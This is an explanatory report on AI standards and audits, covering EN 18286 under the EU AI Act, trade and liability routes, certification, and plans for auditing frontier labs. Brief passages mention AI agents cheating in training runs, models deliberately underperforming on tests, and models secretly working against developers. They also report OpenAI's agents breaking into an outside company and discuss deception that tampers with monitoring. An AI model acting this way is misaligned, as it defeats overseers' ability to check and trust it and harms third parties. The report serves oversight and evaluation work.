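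| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global group, like SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

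The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements, but they show why nobody has found a procedure that is both quick and widely accepted. Fort proposes using all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. This was mostly a plan when Fort wrote it in August 2024, and the institutes' involvement in standards had been "fairly limited".

Institutes that test AI models could be most useful on questions that a committee can't settle by discussion, such as what share of an AI agent's training runs a person should repeat to check for cheating. Suppose an agent carries out 400 runs in one night and cheats in four of them. A person who repeats 5 percent of the runs, chosen at random, has only about a 19 percent chance of picking at least one of those four. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to repeat more than half. An institute could measure how often agents cheat and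 whether repeating a run exposes it, and the committee could then base the required share on those results.

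## How voluntary standards gain force through law, trade and purchasing

No lab has to use the sample size a committee agrees on. ISO, CEN and CENELEC can't fine a company for ignoring a standard. Companies mostly follow standards because something else depends on it, such as access to a market, a contract or the outcome of a lawsuit. The clearest example in AI is EN 18286:2026, a process standard and the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

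### The legal duty behind EN 18286

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires each provider to have a written quality management system and lists 13 things it must contain.

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, it needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including when it changes the software. It also needs procedures for designing the software, for testing it before, during and after development, and for collecting and labelling data. After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents to the authorities. It must also keep records and specify each manager's responsibilities.

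Article 17 gives little detail on how to do any of this well. In May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply it by April 2025. They missed the deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, but CEN and CENELEC missed that one too.

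### Why the EU did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 came out seven months after the first request, so adopting it would have saved a lot of time. The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards, but only if they are consistent with the Act's definitions, aims and requirements. The different meanings of "risk" were one obstacle. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that another was the choice of controls. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select its controls from a list, whereas a standard that supports the Act can't leave such choices to the company.

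ISO/IEC 42001 also has gaps. In *EN 18286*, written for BSI, the UK's national standards body, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared it with Article 17. They found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for legal compliance, on reporting serious incidents to the authorities or on communicating with regulators.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation, or part of one, manages AI | How a provider manages a defined set of AI systems |
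| Main aim | Responsible development and use of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Controls | The organisation selects them and justifies its choices | The provider can't pick freely from a list |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The two standards also define quality differently. In the ISO 9000 family, quality means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while in EN 18286 it means meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. If the Lyon company's software unlawfully rejected older applicants, its quality would be poor under EN 18286 even if every employer who bought it was satisfied.

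ISO/IEC 42001 has still become an ordinary European standard, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. This gives it no special status under the Act.

### What EN 18286 requires

About half of EN 18286 would be familiar to a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001. Under both standards, managers adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, set objectives, train staff and review the results. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap in these areas as high.

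The rest covers each AI system from first idea to retirement. The provider works out which legal requirements apply to the system, turns them into design requirements, and checks at set points that the system meets them. It also manages data, technical documents, suppliers and any later changes. If the Lyon company sells three products, it can use the same testing procedure for all three, but it needs separate evidence for each.

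The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also has a clause on environmental sustainability and an advisory annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system might affect. EN 18286 doesn't contain a full method for managing risk because CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard for that.

The Lyon company has to control how its engineers design and test the software long before anyone buys it. But this duty exists only because the company will put the software on the market or into use. The Act exempts AI that a company develops solely for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a system is ready for the market. Use inside the company can count, so the Lyon company would still be a provider if it built the software only to choose its own staff.

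### From draft to presumption of conformity

JTC 21, the European AI committee, got approval to start work on the standard in October 2024. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

At that point the standard still had no special legal effect, because the Commission first had to check that its content matched the Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October. The process took about three years and five months from the first request, which was later than the Act's timetable required but well below the 6.1-year average for harmonised standards.

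The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. Suppose a French regulator doubts that the Lyon company's testing procedures satisfy Article 17. The company would have to show that they do if it had designed them itself, but if it follows EN 18286, the regulator has to show that they don't, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The regulator can still do this, and can also look for evidence that the company has not followed the standard in practice.

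The presumption applies only to Article 17, and only to the requirements in it that the standard covers. An annex to the standard must list those requirements. The other articles in the table have separate standards, all still in development in October 2026. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Standard | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Not yet |
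| 10 | Data | prEN 18284 | Not yet |
| 12 to 14 | Logs, information for users, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Not yet |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Not yet |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Not yet |
| 17 | Quality management system | EN 18286 | Since 14 October 2026 |

The Lyon company could therefore follow EN 18286 perfectly and still be unable to rely on it in a dispute about whether its training data were biased. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration because the standard covers only one of the AI Act's more than one hundred articles.

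Frontier developers get even less from it, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission points developers of these models to the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity. A frontier developer would need EN 18286 only if it also provided a high-risk system, for example by selling its own hiring software.

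### How late standards delayed the law

The duties for most high-risk systems, including hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. No harmonised standards were ready, so providers would have had to interpret the Act for themselves. The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Duties for hiring software and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

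According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), complying had become harder than expected because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on. CEN and CENELEC were therefore not responsible for the whole delay.

Still, a private committee's timetable affected when a public law took effect. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to when standards or other support became available, which would have given the committee more influence. The final text fixes the dates, so another late standard won't automatically postpone them.

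An arrangement like this gives companies that dislike a law a reason to work slowly on its standards. A more ordinary explanation for the AI delays is that the subject is difficult, and the Commission itself described it as technically complex and novel. Governments that rely on standards still need a plan for when the standards are late. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, though these would also take time and technical staff.

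The Commission's request for the remaining standards expires on 28 February 2027. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforming the whole European standardisation system to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. It would let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). This would help companies plan, but it could make a draft hard to change once they had built their procedures around it.

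### What world trade rules require

Trade rules can push a country to use international standards when it writes its first AI law. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. A rule that follows those standards and serves a legitimate aim such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other governments can challenge that presumption.

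Peru used this obligation against the EU in a dispute over tinned fish. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one European species, while an international food standard also allowed it for other species with a suitable label, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It also decided that the complaining country must show that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate.

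If the US complained that the EU had ignored ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to show that the standard could serve the purpose of Article 17. That would be difficult, given the gaps that Naderi and colleagues found. Even if the US won, it might not gain much. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has lacked the members it needs to hear cases, so a losing government can usually stall a ruling by appealing.

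The agreement covers documents that set out "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". A rule on how a company tests the AI in a medical scanner fits that definition, because the testing affects the scanner a hospital buys. A rule on how a lab supervises an experimental model it will never sell relates to no product, so Cihon did not expect the agreement to help with fundamental research.

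Much commercial AI may also fall outside the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which applies to goods. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet is probably buying a service, and the WTO's separate agreement on services puts less pressure on members to use international standards. The EU notified its draft AI Act to other WTO members as a technical regulation in 2021, which makes sense for AI in goods such as scanners and toys but doesn't settle whether the goods agreement covers chatbots.

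Even where the agreement applies, it can influence a government's choice of standard only once that government has decided to regulate. It doesn't require governments to regulate AI or directly require companies to adopt a standard.

### Governments as customers

A government can also require its suppliers to follow a standard, without passing a law for the whole market. Such requirements did much to shape modern quality management. In 1959 the US military published MIL-Q-9858, which required contractors to run a quality programme, and similar defence standards influenced the British standard that became the model for ISO 9000.

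The Pentagon still makes meeting standards a condition of its contracts. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. A company that handles certain sensitive but unclassified information has to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the US standards institute, on matters such as staff training and who can open files. Some companies can assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor. Contractors must also pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the same information. The requirements already existed, but a company that fails to meet them can now lose the contract.

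A public buyer could treat AI the same way. A city buying a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits could require bidders to test it with real claimants and keep the results. European procurement law allows authorities to ask about the process behind a product, and to require quality certificates from independent bodies as long as they accept equivalent evidence. But the conditions must relate to what the authority is buying. The city could therefore ask how a bidder trained this chatbot, but it could not require the bidder to adopt a safety policy for all its research.

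Procurement requirements can thus affect how AI systems are developed, but only systems that someone wants to sell to a government. Their influence depends on how much the seller needs the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract of that size would give a government office a lot of influence over a small supplier, but little over how Google develops AI.

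Governments can also use their buying power to ask for less caution. A defence ministry might prefer a lab that removes restrictions on its models, and could reward the lab for doing so in the same contract it uses to enforce a security standard.

### Large buyers and their suppliers

Private companies can set conditions for their suppliers too. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates within a few years. A small maker of door handles had little choice if Ford was its main customer. The requirement took effect without ISO or any government having to inspect the factory first.

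The AI Act encourages similar demands. If the Lyon company builds its software on another company's language model, it remains responsible for the finished system, so EN 18286 requires it to manage its suppliers. The Act also requires a written agreement for the supplier to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply, though some free and open-source components are exempt. The model's developer may therefore have to answer questions about its testing even though it doesn't sell hiring software.

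But the Lyon company has little bargaining power, unlike Ford, which had many suppliers to choose from. It can choose from only a handful of frontier developers, each with thousands of customers like it, so it will probably get whatever standard document the developer already publishes. A large bank or cloud provider could ask for more, and the certificates that developers advertise for their commercial products suggest that such customers do.

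Pressure from customers also covers only the products they buy. A bank wants to know whether the model will leak its data or give its clients bad advice. It has much less reason to pay for an audit of models that the developer uses only internally.

### Courts and insurers

Liability doesn't depend on a sale, so someone harmed by a company's carelessness may be able to sue even if they were never a customer. A court can then use a standard to help decide what a careful company would have done. In 2026, OpenAI's internal models broke into a company that had not bought them, and that company could still have asked a court whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Of all these routes, liability applies most broadly to research, but only after something has gone wrong.

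A company can be held liable even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios, which could have warned them about the weather. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI lab that followed a weak standard could lose a case for the same reason.

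Some laws refer to standards explicitly. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that could support a company's defence. Texas's law, in effect since January 2026, gives a company a defence in some cases if it finds a violation itself and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or another recognised one. Such provisions reward adoption directly, but they may also protect a company that adopted a framework mostly on paper.

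The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers of medical AI systems another reason to follow harmonised standards once they exist, because following them makes it easier to show that a system complied.

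An insurer can bring some of this pressure forward by asking about a company's precautions before selling it a policy. Insurers have done so with other technologies. New electrical equipment was causing fires, so in 1894 they backed the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025 with a similar idea, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

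For now, many insurers seem to prefer avoiding AI risk to covering it. Verisk, which writes policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask how carefully a company tests its AI.

Insurers also need records of past losses to work out which precautions deserve a lower premium. They can collect these for common problems, such as an AI customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the damage from a catastrophe would exceed everything a lab owns, the lab also has little financial reason to insure against the full amount, since it could never pay the excess.

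### How two earlier standards spread between countries

Researchers have studied how some of these pressures worked for ISO 9000 and ISO 14001, which many companies adopted even though no worldwide law required them to.

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) examines ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998 to explain why companies adopted the standard faster in some countries than in others. The worldwide total grew roughly tenfold in those years, to about 272,000.

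They found that governments and foreign multinationals were important sources of pressure, which fits the experience with military contracts and carmakers. Certificates also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other. Adoption was also linked among countries with similar positions in world trade, which therefore tended to compete for the same customers. If Malaysian electronics firms get certificates, for example, Thai firms may follow for fear of losing orders.

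*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) examines whether trade discouraged firms from adopting ISO 14001, since exporters might avoid environmental costs to keep their prices low. It covers 108 countries over seven years and measures how common certificates were in each country's export markets, giving more weight to the markets that bought more.

As a simplified example, suppose one market has 50 certificates per million people and another has 5. A country that sends 80 percent of its exports to the first and 20 percent to the second gets a score of 41. A country with the opposite pattern gets 14, even if it exports just as much. Prakash and Potoski found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had themselves adopted the standard.

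Both studies are good evidence that a process standard can spread through trade without an international inspector, but weaker evidence about why it spreads. Countries that trade a lot with each other also tend to share languages, consultants and owners, and these influences are hard to separate completely. The studies also count certificates rather than measure improvements.

### Do rules get weaker or stronger across borders?

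Governments fear that strict AI rules will drive companies to countries with looser ones, which would lead governments everywhere to lower their requirements. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a large market can instead spread its rules to other countries, which she calls the Brussels effect. A company follows the EU's rules everywhere if the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate version for other countries would cost too much.

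Process standards seem well suited to spreading beyond the jurisdiction that requires them. Training a large model is so expensive that a developer won't usually train one to meet European rules and a separate one for other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung of GovAI, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), expected parts of the AI Act to spread this way, especially through large US companies with high-risk systems.

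Developers can much more easily vary what happens after training. They can switch on a safeguard for European users only, or keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Rules about release are therefore less likely to spread beyond the EU than rules about training, and the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly concern finished systems.

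CEN and CENELEC's members must adopt European standards as national standards without changing them, so EN 18286 will become a national standard in 34 countries whether or not companies use it. Seven of these countries are outside the EU, including the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye. A British company could follow EN 18286 without selling anything in the EU.

It might not gain much by doing so. Naderi and colleagues examined how each clause of EN 18286 would apply to providers whose systems are not high-risk. They judged that an auditor could assess about 47 percent of the standard as written and another 37 percent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 percent, which includes much of the strategy for legal compliance, loses its meaning without the AI Act. Since "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the law, they warn that a certificate could mean almost nothing where the law doesn't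 apply. BSI sells certification, so its staff had no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

The Digital Omnibus gives some support to the fear of a race to the bottom. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, it lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, though the EU maintains that it has not reduced the level of protection. The regulation also cites competitiveness as one reason for helping companies comply. But the EU delayed its rules mainly because companies and authorities weren't ready, and it kept most of them.

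The evidence from ISO 14001 suggests that trade can raise standards when buyers in important markets ask for them. Prakash and Potoski studied a voluntary standard, so their evidence doesn't show that governments never weaken their laws to attract business. European customers for hiring software or medical AI will have a legal reason to ask for standards, and foreign suppliers will probably adapt. A lab's internal research has no customers or export market, so a country could offer looser rules on that research to attract AI labs without making their products harder to sell abroad.

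## How audits and certificates check compliance

A customer, court or insurer can reward a company for following a standard only if somebody can find out whether it does. Most checks take one of four forms.

| Check | Who carries it out | Example in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | A lab announces that it followed its own safety framework | Outsiders have only the company's word |
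| Customer audit | A buyer, or someone the buyer hires | A bank examines how a chatbot supplier protects its data | The buyer looks only at what it buys |
| Third-party certification | An independent body that the company usually chooses and pays | Schellman certifies Anthropic's AI management system | The auditor wants repeat business |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | The EU's AI Office demands a developer's documents | Officials may lack staff and expertise |

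Officials can insist on seeing a file. If a lab won't show it to a certification body or a customer, the certification body can only refuse the certificate, and the customer can only buy from another company.

### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. Suppose the company with the pharmacy chatbot applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

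The auditors start by reading the company's documents, including the scope, the risk criteria, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits. They use these to judge whether the company is ready and to decide what to look at when they visit. If the company has never audited itself, they will probably tell it to do that first.

On site, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview the head of clinical content, watch the Polish-speaking pharmacist review some answers, and compare the check sheets with the list of releases. They don't have time to read every sheet, so they take a sample. The company's software blocks a release until someone uploads a sheet. Suppose it accepts any file, and three of the year's 40 releases went out with blank sheets. If the auditors open eight sheets at random, they have about a 50 percent chance of finding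 a blank one.

One blank sheet would probably count as a minor nonconformity, and the company would only need to give the auditors an acceptable plan for fixing it. Several blank sheets could show that the control doesn't work, which would make the nonconformity major. The auditors would then have to confirm that the problem was fixed before the company could get a certificate. If they can't confirm this within six months, they have to repeat the site audit.

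Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, such as Amazon's follow-up audit in November 2025. They check part of the system, any complaints and changes, and the problems found last time. Before the certificate expires, they examine the whole system again. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate at any point if the company stops meeting the requirements.

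A yearly audit works well for a factory that makes the same door handles every year. But a frontier developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor could discover that the developer skipped a safety test for one of them long after millions of people had started using it.

### Who checks the auditors

A certification body could make good money selling easy certificates. Accreditation is supposed to prevent this. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, reads the certification body's files and watches its auditors on real audits. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a customer in Japan has some reason to trust a certificate from Ohio. Under the independence rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, a certification body may not sell advice on management systems, and it must wait at least two years after carrying out a company's internal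 audits before certifying that company.

None of this ensures that the auditor understands AI. An auditor with 20 years of factory experience could confirm that a lab has a test plan without noticing that the tests are useless. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to address this. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for the people who work in it. Amazon and Anthropic were already certified by then, so their first auditors qualified before these rules were final.

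Better qualifications don't change auditors' financial incentives. The lab pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body, and a strict certification body may lose clients to a lenient one. An accreditation body can punish leniency only if it notices it.

### The company that passed its audits with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it was approved to use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system as a "notified body", an organisation that checks manufacturers of medical devices under EU law. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never looked at PIP's business records or asked for tests of the implants.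 PIP's founder later admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received the implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017). She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

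The court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read the company's business records, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court saw the notified body's role as protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it.

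National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts rejected similar claims, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

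The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and to test some of the products. These checks would have made PIP's fraud much harder, though years can still pass between visits.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

PIP deceived its auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many auditors knew the truth and reported something else.

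Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits since 1996, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

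Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard.

Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than 58 percent of plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

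This is unusually good evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from attracting better auditors. However, the researchers changed several things at once, including how auditors got their work, how they were paid and how often they were checked, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The plants also had a reason to respond, since the regulator received the reports and could fine plants or shut them down.

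### What an auditor of a frontier developer would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI labs. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the work well and would benefit from more of it.

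The plan's main recommendation is to audit the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still badly wrong about the lab. The public chatbot might be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards and access to more tools, or the lab might loosen a filter the week after the audit. In both cases, as with PIP's silicone, people would be using a product that the auditor did not examine.

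An auditor would need to see several versions of a model, including one with its safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do if they failed. The auditor would also need training logs, incident reports, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. Records of computing use matter too, because a lab that can't account for a large amount of computing may have trained a model it didn't disclose.

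Few labs would agree to all of this at once, and not every audit needs it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information, a few interviews | Practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
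| 2: Moderate | Months | Unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews across departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Full access, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

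The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When the paper came out in January 2026, nobody could yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Level 4 is meant for the highest-stakes cases, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the US and China.

The labels would be useful even if no lab ever went beyond level 2. An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and finds no sign that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack has learned something, but much less than most people would assume from the word "audited".

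### What outside evaluators get now

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users and tested a model once instead of following it over time. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level 1.

Developers also had some influence over what evaluators published. When METR reviewed how OpenAI had assessed the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI checked the text before publication. METR (2025) disclosed that it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

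Access improved in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

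- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

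Apollo is sending six people for four months. They can see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. This access is close to level 2 in depth, but their work covers only a few questions. For example, even an excellent report wouldn't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, because it protects confidential information while making it hard for OpenAI to hide that it is withholding something.

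In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an auditor learns less from interviews if staff think they could be fired for a frank answer.

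### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In most AI audits, the company picks the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI auditors would be enough.

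Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. They can't audit their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would affect their judgement. Anyone who was responsible for the matter at the company in the previous 12 months can't work on the audit. Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential.

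The laws don't require companies to have audits, but an audit under them can count as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. Companies can also choose their own auditors. The laws would exclude an auditor who owned shares in OpenAI, but not one who softened a report in the hope that the company would hire them again.

Several proposals would come closer to what worked in Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay auditors from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In November an expert panel advised California to require independent audits and consider having state officials assign the auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic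 releases*. For the repeat checks, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The US created a similar body for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

Auditors would still face some pressure if someone other than the lab paid them, because labs also control access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs. American AI labs can mostly refuse to let an auditor in, which Gujarat's plants could not do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of the largest developers. OpenAI supports that part of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

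### Too few people to do the work

Nobody has a reliable count of qualified AI auditors, partly because there is no agreed qualification and California's register won't open until 2027, but the number is clearly small. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

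Apollo's work at OpenAI will take 24 person-months. If each of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored had a similar assessment twice a year, the assessments would occupy 48 people full-time. That is more people than METR employs, and the assessments would cover only one subject.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting organisations combine their skills. For example, a large accounting firm could examine how a lab makes decisions while biologists test its model's knowledge of viruses. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole report. This should help, but an accounting firm can't quickly replace people who can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

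### What developers object to

Labs worry that auditors will leak valuable research, perhaps to a rival they also audit. Companies considering a merger already deal with this problem by letting a small team read the files in a controlled room. AI auditors could likewise work on the lab's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its information hidden from the other, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

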